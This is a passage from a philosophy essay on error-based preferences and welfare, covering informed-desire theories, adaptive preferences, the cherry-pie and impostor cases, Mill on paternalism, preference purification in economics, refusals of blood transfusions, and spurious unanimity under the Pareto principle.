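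If Jian is right, Humeans have to accept at least one limit on what people can rationally want, which is that it must be possible. By that principle, if there are no souls, the missionary's desire to save them gives him no reason to act, but the principle doesn't settle what he should want instead. It also doesn't count against the student's wish to be a lawyer, since she can become one. If we think her wish was mistaken because she would hate the work, we need Sobel's explanation as well as Jian's.

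Most people seem to care about both enjoying their lives and getting what they want. In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues asked people how well life had gone for characters such as Richard, a painter. They varied whether he was happy, whether he had wanted to be a painter and whether he had succeeded. All three affected people's answers, especially happiness. But no version gave Richard a false belief about painting, so the answers don't show whether people would discount a desire based on one.

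### Wanting only what is within reach

In Aesop's fable, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. If they are sweet, he has a false belief and we can correct it. But suppose he knows they are sweet and has stopped liking sweet things because he can never have them. He would pass any test of whether he is informed.

Jon Elster took the fable as the starting point of his book *Sour Grapes* (1983). He used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people unknowingly adjust to fit what they can get, as distinct from deliberately training oneself to be content with what is possible. He also suggested that if a person is free both to do something and not to do it, her wish to do it can't be a product of having no choice. So we could test the fox's preference by moving the grapes within his reach. If he eats them happily, he had probably given up on grapes only because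 he couldn't get them.

Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in a village in southern India who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they didn't think of themselves as malnourished or their conditions as unhealthy. Their beliefs about their health were false, and learning the facts could help them see what they lacked.

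She also writes about Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. The kiln promoted men to better-paid work but not women, and Jayamma accepted this without protest. She was right that she had no chance of promotion. To see what an informed adviser would say, we can invent figures for how good each outcome would be for her.

| Outcome | How good it is for Jayamma |
|---|---|
| She carries bricks and doesn't long for promotion | 5 |
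| She carries bricks and longs for promotion | 3 |
| The kiln promotes her | 8 |

Railton's adviser imagines being in Jayamma's actual circumstances, where promotion is impossible. He would want her not to long for it, because longing would only make her unhappy. This may be good advice, but it doesn't show that she loses nothing by staying where she is. To see what she loses, we have to ask the adviser to compare all three outcomes, including the promotion that the kiln's owner has ruled out. If we ask the question this way, we can use an informed-preference theory to criticise her situation.

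The harder case is a woman who would turn down a promotion if the kiln offered her one. She might accept it after meeting women who do the better-paid job, or after trying it for a month. Brandt would encourage her to think repeatedly about what the job is like before deciding. But if she has tried both jobs, understands them and still prefers carrying bricks, an informed-preference theory gives us no grounds for saying that carrying bricks is worse for her.

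Nussbaum judges the woman's situation by a list of things that every person should be able to do and be, such as having good health and being able to seek work on equal terms with others, rather than by what the woman wants alone. She can therefore object to the kiln's treatment of women without claiming that any of them has a false belief. The woman could still choose to carry bricks, because the list requires only that she have these opportunities. But the list needs a defence, since people who know all the relevant facts may disagree about what belongs on it.

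We also can't dismiss a preference just because someone formed it when their options were limited. A man who loses the use of his legs may take up chess and come to love it. Without the injury, he might have kept playing football and never learned the game. He isn't wrong to love chess, and it may be one of the best things in his life, even if he also wishes he could still walk.

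## Counting only what is wanted for its own sake

Informed-preference theories correct a person's wants before counting them. A rival approach leaves those wants as they are but counts only what the person wants for its own sake. If Lonnie, the dehydrated traveller, wanted milk only to settle his stomach, his wish for milk doesn't count, so we don't need to correct it.

The blog post *Theorizing about desire* (2008) gives the example of a prisoner who wants a hacksaw so he can escape. If the hacksaw proves useless, having it is no consolation. And if he escapes without one, he has everything he wanted. If we counted the hacksaw separately, we would have to say he is better off escaping with one than without.

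We still need facts to judge what is good for someone. In the penicillin case, we need to know what the drug does so we can tell whether the sister will live, but we don't have to work out what her sibling would want if he knew more.

### Do we want the means at all?

Many philosophers who think a good life consists in getting what we want have assumed that they must appeal to what we would want with better information. Murphy (1999) rejects this assumption in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. If the assumption were right, the objections that Sobel and Rosati raised against fully informed advisers would threaten every theory of this kind.

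There seem to be two reasons to appeal to information. Doing so would remove some desires that don't seem to count, such as Lonnie's desire for milk, and add some that do, such as a desire for clear liquids. Murphy thinks neither reason is good enough.

One way to deal with misguided desires for means is to deny that we have desires for means at all. Pruss (2010), in *Instrumental desire*, passes on an argument for this that he got from Murphy. We attribute desires to people to explain what they do. If a woman wants to be healthy and believes that jogging will make her healthy, we already know why she jogs, and adding a desire to jog explains nothing more. If jogging is ruining her knees, she has a false belief but no mistaken desire, much as Hume said.

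We can treat the missing desires in the same way. Clear liquids are good for Lonnie because he already wants to feel better and they would help. We don't have to give him an imaginary desire to drink them.

Pruss also argues from the strength of desires. Suppose the woman wants to be healthy with a strength of 10 and is certain that jogging is both necessary and enough for health. She should then be motivated to jog with a strength of 10. A separate desire to jog would push the total above 10, making her keener on the means than on the end, which is irrational. One reader replied that he knows he could get money by stealing from his employer but isn't seriously motivated to do it. Pruss answered that the reader's reasons against stealing outweigh the motivation.

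Desires for means may also exist but partly consist of the desires and beliefs that explain them, a view Cox (2020) examines. We don't have to choose between these accounts to judge welfare, because a desire that adds nothing to a person's good makes no difference to the judgment, whether or not it exists. But people can also be badly informed about things they want for their own sake.

### The cherry pie

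In *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, Heathwood (2014) imagines that he badly wants a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that he has recently developed a severe allergy to cherries. He doesn't want the pie as a means to anything, so we can't dismiss his desire as we dismissed the prisoner's desire for a hacksaw. An informed-preference theorist would say that he probably wouldn't want the pie if he knew what it would do to him.

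Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, argues instead that satisfying a desire can be good in itself but bad on balance, because it frustrates other desires. On the theory he defends there, satisfying a terminal desire adds the strength of that desire to a person's welfare, and frustrating it subtracts the same amount.

Suppose a woman with the allergy wants to eat the pie, and her desire has a strength of 6. She also wants to avoid feeling ill and to go hiking tomorrow.

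| Desire | Strength | She eats the pie | She leaves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| To eat the pie | 6 | +6 | −6 |
| Not to feel ill | 8 | −8 | +8 |
| To go hiking | 5 | −5 | +5 |
| Total | | −7 | +7 |

She is 14 points better off not eating the pie, and we have counted only desires she already has. If the allergy were fatal, she wouldn't be alive to have her desires frustrated, but she would lose all the satisfactions of the years she might have lived.

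Heathwood would defend giving the pie +6, even though it makes her ill, by asking us to compare the two lives up to a few minutes after the meal, before any illness starts. The life in which she has enjoyed a slice of pie is going better so far than the one in which she is still longing for it.

This explanation also works if she would still crave the pie after learning about the allergy. A theory that discounts only the desires people would lose if they knew the facts would then have to count the craving in full. Railton's adviser could still tell her not to eat the pie, but Heathwood's explanation doesn't require an adviser.

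We might also doubt that she got what she wanted. Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019), in *Getting what you want*, point out that spoiled milk wouldn't satisfy someone's desire to drink milk. Perhaps the woman wanted only pie that was safe for her to eat. The +6 would then become −6, and eating the pie would look even worse.

Heathwood adds a rule that getting a thing benefits a person only if she still wants it while she is getting it. This rule covers the fruit that Hume longed for. If he bites into it, finds it bland and loses interest, eating it does him no good, and we don't have to ask what an informed Hume would have wanted.

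### Wanting something and being attracted to it

If we add up satisfied desires, it seems we can benefit people by giving them new desires that are easy to satisfy. Derek Parfit imagined offering someone an addictive drug. She will wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection, and he will make sure she always has a supply. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If each morning's desire has a strength of 5, she gains 1,825 points a year. Parfit thought it implausible that she would be any better off.

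Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, responds by distinguishing two senses of "want". In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. In the other sense, she wants what she is genuinely attracted to, meaning that the prospect appeals to her and she feels some enthusiasm for it. Heathwood thinks only genuine attraction matters to welfare. On his view, the addict gains nothing if she injects herself each morning without enthusiasm. If she loves the drug and it does no harm, he accepts that it benefits her, as a new hobby might.

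We often do things that don't attract us. In one of Heathwood's examples, you and a friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. You say you are full, your friend eats it, and you never regret your choice. You got what you most wanted in the behavioural sense, but you gave up something for your friend. Similarly, a smoker who spends a month resisting cigarettes does what he most wants, in that sense, every day, and has a terrible month.

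Heathwood also considers a being that plays chess as IBM's computer Deep Blue did. It tries to win, but nothing appeals to it and it doesn't mind losing. He thinks winning does it no good.

If he is right, we can't read a person's welfare from her actions even when all her beliefs are true. If we solved the problem of Mr Smith's bets and knew exactly which credences and utilities lay behind someone's choices, we could predict what she would choose if we corrected her beliefs. But the smoker's utility function would show only that he ranks a month without cigarettes above a month with them, not how miserable he would be without them. Economists have liked the behavioural sense partly because choices are easier to observe than attractions, but Heathwood replies that this doesn't make it the right measure of welfare.

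His distinction also causes trouble for the rule that only terminal values count. He describes a father who very much wants to see A grades on his son's report card. The father may want them only for what they will lead to, but getting them still seems good for him. Suppose he is thrilled because he wrongly believes that a medical school will look at these grades. His preference is for a means and rests on an error, but he is also attracted to the grades themselves. If attraction is what matters, he gains something when he sees them. So mistaken preferences for means may sometimes count, and the prisoner's hacksaw is an easy case partly because few people are attracted to hacksaws themselves.

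### The impostor

Suppose a woman wants to share her life with her husband, for its own sake and more than anything else. A year ago an impostor took his place, and she never finds out. Her mistake may frustrate none of her other desires, so we can't say it is bad for her on that ground, as we did about the pie. She is also as devoted as ever, so Heathwood's rule about still wanting a thing while getting it doesn't help either.

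*Desires based on false beliefs* (2010), another blog post, points out that a desire can depend on a false belief in different ways. The belief may be part of what the person wants, so that she can't get what she wants if the belief is false. It may be a condition of the desire, so that the desire lapses if the belief is false. Or it may merely have caused the desire, in which case the desire counts as usual whether the belief is true or false. If the wife's desire has a strength of 9, these readings give very different results.

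| What she wants | Value to her of life with the impostor |
|---|---|
| To be with her husband | −9 |
| To be with this man, on condition that he is her husband | 0 |
| To be with this man, whoever he is | +9 |

The bottom row fits a woman who has fallen in love with the impostor himself. She may have done so only because she mistook him for her husband, but he is now the man she wants.

The middle row fits revenge better than love. The post discusses Parfit's example of a man who wants to hurt someone he falsely believes has injured him. Most people in his position want the other person to suffer only if that person is guilty. When such a man learns the truth, he won't normally feel that he missed a chance to hurt someone. But the wife would feel that she had lost a year with her husband, which suggests that her desire was frustrated all along.

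So the top row seems right for her, but it implies that something she never notices is making her life much worse. Heathwood thinks the simple theory he defended in 2005 is probably false for a related reason. It counts desires about things that never affect our lives, such as a wish that a stranger we met on a train will recover from an illness. If the stranger's recovery does us no good when we never hear of it, an undetected impostor may not harm the wife either.

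In *Reviving Hedonism*, Fanciullo (2020) develops a theory on which what is good for us is the experience of seeing ourselves as getting what we are genuinely attracted to. The wife sees herself as living with her husband, so on this theory her false belief does not in itself make her worse off.

Fanciullo's theory gives less weight to enjoying cruel or worthless things, so it might seem inconsistent to overlook false beliefs. He replies that "defective" has two senses. In the first, something is defective when it fails at what it is for, as a belief does when it is false and a desire does when it is unsatisfied. A cruel desire may be satisfied, but it is defective in the second sense because it falls below a moral standard. His theory treats beliefs and desires alike, since neither a false belief nor an unsatisfied desire lowers a person's welfare in itself. Her welfare depends on how she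 takes the world to be.

The drawback is that, on this view, a deceived life can be as good as a real one. Fanciullo discusses an example from the philosopher Eden Lin about two men whose lives feel exactly the same to them. Adam lives in the real world, while Bill spends his whole life connected to a machine that produces his experiences, and nobody knows he exists. Lin thinks Adam's life is at least somewhat better for him than Bill's is for Bill.

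Fanciullo compares our reaction to stories in which someone is deceived but never disappointed with our feelings about a friend who has always let us down. Even if we knew she would turn up this time, we would hesitate to say we could count on her. He thinks our intuitions about welfare track what has reliably led to enjoyment. Deception usually leads to disappointment, so we might go on thinking it bad for people even in a story where it can't.

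That may explain some of our unease about Bill. But the wife wants her husband, and would presumably have refused the offer of a perfect double, so if we count how things seem to her, we are no longer counting what she wants.

### A god who doesn't exist

Suppose a nun wants above all to be close to God, but there is no god. If we count this desire as frustrated, her welfare falls every day for forty years. Her life may then rank among the worst imaginable, even though she is serene and well loved. It seems more extreme to say this about her than about the wife.

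We could say instead that she wants to be close to God on the condition that God exists. Then her devotion does her no harm, but it does her no good either, although she has built her life around it. She would probably also reject this description, since she doesn't think of God's existence as a condition that might not be met.

A third possibility is that she wants to pray, sing and care for the sick for their own sake, and that her belief in God only led her to want these things. These activities then count in full, because she does them every day. But she might say that praying to nobody is worthless and that she had never wanted to do it.

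She probably has several of these desires at once. She may love the singing for itself, want to pray only if someone hears her, and want to be close to God unconditionally. We could try to separate these desires by asking what she would want if there were no god, but she may be unable to imagine that or may not know, just as the missionary didn't know what to want once he stopped believing in souls. Fanciullo's theory avoids the problem by counting the closeness she believes she has, but it then treats her life as equally good for her whether or not God exists, other things being equal, and she would disagree with that.

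### Where the two approaches disagree

Informed-preference theories and theories that count actual terminal desires give the same answer about penicillin, usually about the pie, and often about revenge. To find out whether a man's desire for revenge is conditional, we ask whether he would still want to hurt Joe if Joe were innocent. That is very close to asking what he would want if he knew the truth. If he says no, both approaches imply that hurting Joe wouldn't give him anything he wants.

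They disagree if he has come to want Joe to suffer even if Joe is innocent, but would in fact lose this desire on learning that Joe had done nothing. An informed-preference theory can ignore the desire. *Desires based on false beliefs* argues that a theory based on desires has to count it, however strange it seems, because the false belief is now only a cause. (It could be good for him to get what he wants and still be very wrong to hurt Joe.)

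The post supports this with an imaginary brain implant that would make you crave grass if you learned a certain fact about plant biology. In a sense, your present diet depends on your ignorance of that fact. But this is no reason to start eating grass, so a desire isn't mistaken merely because information would change it.

A defender of informed preferences could reply that the two cases differ. If we ask the man why he wants Joe to suffer, he may say, falsely, that Joe injured him. Nobody would give ignorance of plant biology as a reason for eating bread. The post's answer would presumably be that if the injury is still his reason, his desire is conditional after all. That answer works only if every desire a person holds for a reason lapses when the reason turns out to be false, but the wife's desire to be with her husband doesn't seem to lapse.

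The implant example works better as an argument about people who have made no mistake. Gibbard's diner, who would lose his appetite if he vividly pictured digestion, gets what he wants from dinner with his friends. On a theory of actual desires, the dinner is good for him because he wants it, while an informed-preference theory needs an adviser who takes his actual tastes into account to reach the same conclusion.

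The two approaches can also give different results for desires a person lacks but would have if she knew more. Acquired tastes cause little trouble, because an adviser wouldn't recommend a rare wine to a beginner who couldn't appreciate it.

The nun is a harder case. Suppose that if she had known at twenty that there was no god, she would have wanted to be a doctor. A theory of actual desires gives no weight to a wish she never had, though it can count the satisfactions she would have found in medicine if she had taken it up and come to love it. If she would have found just as many in the convent, the theory gives no reason to think she missed anything by not becoming a doctor. An informed-preference theory can give one, because she would have chosen medicine if she had known the truth.

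## What others may do about a person's mistaken preference

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagines a man about to cross a bridge that has been found unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, Mill thinks anyone may seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty is doing what one wants and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

The bridge case raises the question of what other people may do when they know what is good for someone. Theories of welfare don't answer it. The nun might have had a better life as a doctor, but that wouldn't entitle anyone to drag her out of the convent.

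When harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks others should warn the man and then let him cross if he wants to, because only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes exceptions for children and for people who are delirious, or too agitated or absorbed to think.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the bridge will collapse, and the man gives falling a utility of −100. If crossing only saves him a long walk, worth 1, its expected utility is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 100 = −4.05, so he should go round. If his daughter is in trouble on the far side and reaching her is worth 50, the expected utility is 42.5 and he should cross. An official knows more than the man about the bridge but much less about why he wants to cross it. By warning him, the official can give him the information he lacks and let him weigh the risk against his reasons for crossing.

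Mill would also let the law require warning labels on poisons, because he thinks no buyer could want to remain unaware that a product is poisonous. But he opposes requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because it would always cost money and sometimes keep the poison from people with a good use for it. He may be too confident that information is always welcome, since some people at risk of an incurable inherited disease choose not to be tested for it.

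### Four ways to respond

A manager might discover that one of the employees chose an expensive health plan in the mistaken belief that it covered more doctors. The manager could respond in four ways.

| Response | What the manager does | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Enrols her in the expensive plan | She pays extra for doctors she could have seen anyway |
| Inform | Tells her that both plans cover the same doctors | She may not read the message, or not believe it |
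| Act on the corrected preference | Enrols her in the cheaper plan | She may have had another reason for her choice |
| Make the mistake easier to undo | Lets her change plans in the first three months | People may wait until they fall ill and then switch |

Informing her is usually the best place to start, because the manager doesn't have to guess what else she cares about. If she also hates paperwork, she might keep the expensive plan even after learning the truth. To enrol her in the cheaper plan, the manager would have to know that she had no such reason to keep the expensive one.

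He could also make the cheaper plan the default, expecting most people not to bother changing it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an objection to this sort of policy from the philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch. They contrast rational persuasion with "shaping" people's choices, which means using flaws in how people decide to steer them towards an option. They object that shaping takes away some of a person's control over her decisions, even when it benefits her. The default would also leave her wrong about the doctors, so she could make the same mistake in her next job.

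Acting on someone's corrected preference isn't always the same as doing what is best for her. Fanciullo, in *On Sense and Preference*, discusses Hausman's example of Jill, who would like wine with her dinner but drinks water because she promised her husband she would stay sober. Jill isn't wrong about anything. A host who respected her decision would pour water, though one who thought only of her pleasure would pour wine.

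Mill's discussion of slavery suggests a reason to make mistakes easier to undo. He thinks a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable. But he would not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery, mainly because the person gives up the very freedom that justified letting him choose. He adds that a slave can't leave, so his staying no longer suggests that his position suits him. By the same reasoning, if the employee could change plans at any time and never does, we have better evidence that she wants the one she has, provided she knows what it covers.

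Letting people undo a choice can harm some of them. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, the economists Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) warn that a policy may help people who make one kind of mistake, and barely affect rational people, but harm those who make a different mistake. For example, a right to return shoes helps a customer who misjudged the size, but it may lead another to buy shoes he doesn't need because he wrongly believes he will get round to sending them back.

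### Finding a mistake in someone's bets

The manager could ask the employee what she believed about the doctors. Economists often can observe only people's choices, and Kőszegi and Rabin look for choices that no sensible goal would explain. In a shorter paper, *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), they imagine a woman betting on the next toss of a coin that we can assume is fair.

| What she has just seen | The bet she chooses | The bet she turns down |
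|---|---|---|
| Three heads | $85 if heads, $120 if tails | $120 if heads, $90 if tails |
| Three tails | $120 if heads, $85 if tails | $90 if heads, $120 if tails |

Each bet she chooses is worth $102.50 on average, and each bet she turns down is worth $105. When she has seen no tosses, she takes the better bet in both pairs. It is much more plausible that she believes the gambler's fallacy, the idea that tails is "due" after several heads, than that she enjoys betting on tails after a run of heads and on heads after a run of tails. If she wants as much money as possible on average, her choice after three heads shows that her credence in tails is at least 0.54.

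The 2008 paper describes a way to find her exact credence. She can bet on tails and win $1 with probability 1 − r if tails comes up, or bet on heads and win $1 with probability r if heads comes up. If her credence in tails is p, she thinks her chance of winning is p(1 − r) with tails and (1 − p)r with heads, so she prefers tails exactly when p is larger than r. Her credence is therefore the value of r at which she would switch from tails to heads, and we ask her for that value. The experimenter then draws r at random, so she has no reason to lie. In Kőszegi and Rabin's example, she gives 0.5 if she has seen no tosses, 0.55 after six heads and 0.45 after six tails.

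Once we know about her mistake, we can use it to find out what she likes. After three heads, she prefers a bet that pays 4 apples if heads and 4 oranges if tails to one that pays 5 oranges if heads and 5 apples if tails. This would make no sense if she knew the coin was fair, because the second bet offers the same chance of each fruit and pays one more piece. But she thinks tails is more likely, so she is giving up a piece of fruit for what she sees as a better chance of oranges. After three tails, she wants the oranges on heads instead. We can conclude that she prefers oranges to apples, and someone choosing for her should give her oranges.

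This method assumes that we know the real odds, that she makes the same mistake about fruit as about money, and that a dollar is worth the same to her whichever way the coin lands. The last assumption is reasonable for a coin toss but was false for Mr Smith. Kőszegi and Rabin accept that their method fails when someone already has a stake in the event, as an investor does in the stock market.

Even when we are sure that someone has made a mistake, we may not know which of her preferences to respect. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who would choose to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. Her prediction was wrong, but we may not know why. Perhaps she couldn't imagine the pain beforehand, in which case her later choice is the better guide to her welfare. Or perhaps she knew what she wanted all along and gave in when the pain came,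 in which case her earlier choice is the better guide.

Bernheim and his fellow economist Antonio Rangel set mistaken choices aside instead of interpreting them. As Fumagalli explains, they then count one option as clearly better for a person only if she never chooses the other when both are available.

One of Bernheim and Rangel's examples is American visitors to Britain, who sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although they know that traffic comes from the right. Bernheim and Rangel would ignore that choice and look at what the visitors do when they are paying attention. (A passer-by who pulls one of them back is in the same position as Mill's official with no time to give a warning.) They would likewise ignore the fruit bets that the woman makes after three heads, and see which fruit she takes from a bowl. They don't need a theory of how she goes wrong, but they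 do need some other evidence that she misunderstood, such as a test of what she knows. If she misunderstands most of her options, they will have few choices left to use.

### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues, following Hausman, call this approach "preference purification". They object that it treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. No economist believes this literally, but economists who purify preferences assume that a person would have one consistent set of preferences if we removed her errors. Infante and colleagues think psychology gives us no general reason to expect that.

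In one experiment, students could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The median student valued the mug at $3.12. Other students received the mug first and then said what they would sell it for, and their median price was $7.12. Psychologists can explain the difference, since people give more weight to losing something than to gaining it, but this explanation doesn't imply that either figure is correct.

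Infante and colleagues also imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find his true preference, we might ask what SuperReasoner would choose. SuperReasoner is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, information, attention and self-control. He knows how good the cake will taste and what it will do to his waistline, and he cares about both, as Joe does. If his reasoning doesn't settle which matters more today, he makes no error in reasoning by taking whichever is at the front, and Joe has no hidden preference for us to find.

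Hausman replied that if Joe generally cares about his health and regrets his sugar binges, we can infer that he would rather have fruit. In *'On the Econ within'* (2016), Infante and colleagues answer that Joe regrets the cake when he looks in the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally have regretted not bringing enough money to buy it. We would need a reason to decide that Joe in front of the mirror is the real Joe.

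Fumagalli, who made a similar case in a 2024 paper, replies that nobody has to believe in an inner agent, because we can check whether a person's preferences are consistent and rest on accurate information without asking what mental process produced them. He also cites experiments in which people revised their choices after realising they had preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so consistency seems to be a standard people accept for themselves. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification in much the same way, by treating rationality as a matter of structure, not procedure.

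These replies remove the inner agent, but they leave open what Joe should eat. He could become consistent by always taking the cake or by always taking the fruit. Fumagalli would accept a range of answers in some such cases, so we might say the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to a student. Bernheim, too, allows that people often weigh what matters to them only when they have to choose. Where the range is wide, someone who claims to be acting on a person's corrected preference is partly making the choice for her.

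Plain factual errors are different. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are fairly uncontroversial, such as paying more for the same energy because the tariffs are confusing. The customer wants to pay less however the supplier lays out the tariffs. Similarly, the sibling who withholds penicillin wants the sister to live however we describe the choice, and we don't need to imagine SuperReasoner to see that the sibling is wrong about the drug.

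However, even after we correct an error, a person's preference can depend on how we worded the correction. Suppose a patient refuses an operation because she thinks it kills half of all patients, when it kills one in ten. Her doctor could tell her that 90 in 100 survive or that 10 in 100 die. Both statements correct her mistake, but if she would agree after hearing the first and refuse after hearing the second, she has no single corrected preference for the doctor to act on. He should give her both figures and let her decide, which is another reason to prefer informing people to choosing for them.

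### Two patients who refuse blood

Suppose two adults each know that they will die without a blood transfusion. One refuses it because she wrongly thinks the blood is poisoned. The other is a Jehovah's Witness and refuses because he believes that God forbids him to accept blood.

The frightened patient resembles the man at the bridge. She wants to live, and she refuses the blood only because she believes it is contaminated. Her fear needn't be foolish, since thousands of British patients caught HIV or hepatitis C from contaminated blood products in the 1970s and 1980s. Her doctors should show her the test results or offer to send a sample to a laboratory she trusts. If she loses consciousness before they can do so, and they are sure she had no other reason to refuse, Mill's argument about the bridge seems to support giving her the blood.

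The Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion already accepts what the doctors tell him about blood, so they won't change his mind by repeating that it is safe. But he may be wrong about God. If he refuses only because he expects eternal life in return, and there is no eternal life, his preference is based on an error too.

In *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?* (1997), Julian Savulescu and Richard Momeyer argue that we inform patients so that they will have the true beliefs about their options that they need to direct their own lives. Information won't give patients true beliefs if they reason badly about it, so doctors should also help them think rationally. Savulescu and Momeyer accept that someone may autonomously make an irrational choice, but they think the beliefs behind it should be rational. They consider Jehovah's Witnesses' beliefs about blood irrational,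 and they want doctors to help a Witness examine those beliefs instead of simply noting his refusal of a transfusion. This demands more of a doctor than providing information, but a doctor can attempt it without forcing treatment on anyone.

Gregory Bock, in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* (2012), disputes the claim that the Witnesses' beliefs about blood are irrational and questions whether we should replace the usual standard of informed consent. Witnesses rely on biblical passages such as an instruction in Acts to abstain from blood. Someone who takes the Bible to be the word of God could reason from that passage to refusing a transfusion, even if most Christians read it differently.

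Savulescu and Momeyer could answer that the Witness also needs evidence for his starting point. But then many other religious patients would fail the test, including one who agrees to surgery because she trusts God to guide the surgeon's hand. Doctors don't usually question reasoning like hers. A doctor who examines a patient's faith only when the patient refuses treatment is probably objecting to the refusal, not to how the patient formed his beliefs.

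### Is a religious belief a special case?

The Witness's belief that "God will reject me if I accept blood" is a claim about what an action leads to. In the expected utility formula it belongs with the credences, like the frightened patient's belief that "this blood will poison me." So we can't separate the two cases by saying that the patient is wrong about a fact while the Witness just has different values. We can't rely on truth to separate them either, because an atheist doctor thinks both beliefs are false.

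We can better distinguish the two patients by what each would accept as a correction. The frightened patient agrees that a laboratory could show that she is wrong, so her doctors can correct her by standards she already holds. The Witness and an atheist doctor have no test that both would accept.

This distinction is principled and doesn't give religion a special status. Suppose a Witness refuses a bag of salt water because he thinks it contains blood plasma. He has made the same kind of mistake as the frightened patient, and a nurse can correct it by showing him the label. Another Witness may refuse albumin, a protein taken from blood, because he thinks his church forbids it, when the church leaves that decision to each member's conscience. He, too, would recognise his mistake if someone showed him the church's position.

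It is also much harder to work out what the Witness would want without his belief. The frightened patient will want the blood once she knows it is clean. The Witness, however, may value obedience to God for its own sake. He probably does if he would refuse blood even when certain that God would forgive him. If he lost his faith, he would presumably want to live, but he would also have to rethink much of what he had lived for, as the missionary did. If doctors gave him blood against his will, he would have to live with what he saw as a grave violation, whether or not God exists.

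A harder case is a man who thinks the blood is poisoned and that every laboratory is part of the plot. His belief is about chemistry, but no test would persuade him, just as none would persuade the Witness. He may be too ill to weigh evidence, and then Mill's exception for delirium could apply. But his doctors would need signs of illness other than a strange belief that he won't give up, because many people would say the Witness has one too.

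If he is merely very suspicious, consistency suggests that his doctors should let him refuse as well. This is hard to accept, since he wants to live and the blood would save him. One could argue that doctors should treat him anyway because his aim is clear and only his belief about the means is wrong, while it is less clear that this is true of the Witness. But by that argument, doctors could also override any patient who wants to get better and distrusts their advice, and doctors are sometimes wrong.

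Doctors can often put off the decision. They may be able to slow the bleeding or help the patient's body make more blood, and they can ask him again as his condition changes. He can withdraw a refusal while he is alive and conscious, but nobody can reverse his death or take back a transfusion. It also helps to ask him in private, in case he is refusing only because his family is in the room.

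## Agreement that rests on conflicting beliefs

The frightened patient and her doctors disagreed about the blood, but sometimes people agree on a decision only because at least one of them is wrong. This complicates what economists call the Pareto principle, which holds that if everyone in a group prefers A to B, then A is better for the group. A stronger version adds that A is also better if some people prefer it and the rest don't mind either way.

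### The duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each gives a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to not fighting and −5 to losing, which means dying. Fighting is worthwhile for a man only if his credence that he will win is above 5/6, or about 83 per cent. In the example, both men are at least 85 per cent sure. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose they are both 90 per cent sure:

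EU(fight) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

Both men prefer to fight, so by the Pareto principle the duel is better for them. But their credences in winning add up to 180 per cent, and their actual chances can't add up to more than 100. Neither man is necessarily foolish, since each may have seen only his own target practice. Still, whatever the true chances are, at least one of the men would back down if he knew them. So we can tell that at least one of the two preferences is error-based without knowing anything about duelling, though we can't tell which. In the penicillin case, we had to know what the drug does before we could call a preference error-based.

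In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997), Mongin uses the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on what to do but for conflicting reasons. In his example, a poor country with old traditions could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some of its people think their traditional way of life is backward, and expect the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and customs to end it. The rest treasure that way of life, and expect only a little extra traffic that will make life easier for the poor. Everyone wants the bridge, but some of them will be dismayed by its effects.

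Mongin argues that someone deciding for a group needs a reason, and that a bare preference isn't one. So we have to look at people's reasons for their preferences, and here those reasons conflict. He concludes only that the agreement doesn't settle whether to build the bridge.

Mongin thinks agreement can be spurious even when nobody is wrong about anything. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and help the poor. The "cynics" want the first effect and dislike the second, while the "sentimentalists" want the second and dislike the first. If each group gives 3 to the effect it likes and −1 to the other, both give the bridge a total of 2. Mongin would still call their agreement spurious. This seems too strict, because both groups know what they are getting and think the good outweighs the bad, as people do in any compromise, whereas the duellists can't both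 get what they expect.

### Why a group can't average beliefs and values separately

We might hope to do without agreement by treating the group as a single agent. We would combine everyone's credences into one set, combine their utilities into another, and pick the option with the highest expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, ask whether any method of this kind can meet three conditions:

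- The group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on its members' values.
- If all the members share a belief, the group has it too.
- The group never picks one option when everyone prefers another.

They prove that the only methods that work take the group's beliefs from one member and ignore everyone else's. Their proof covers more than averaging, but we can see the difficulty by averaging the duellists' beliefs and values:

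1. The men's credences that the first man will win are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5.
2. Whoever wins, one man gets 1 and the other gets −5, which average −2.
3. The duel therefore has an expected utility of −2 for the group, and not fighting has 0. The group rejects the duel, although both men want it.

The averages give this result because they combine each man's credences with the other man's utilities as well as with his own.

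| Whose credences | Whose utilities | Expected utility of the duel |
|---|---|---|
| First man's | First man's | 0.4 |
| Second man's | Second man's | 0.4 |
| First man's | Second man's | −4.4 |
| Second man's | First man's | −4.4 |
| Average | | −2 |

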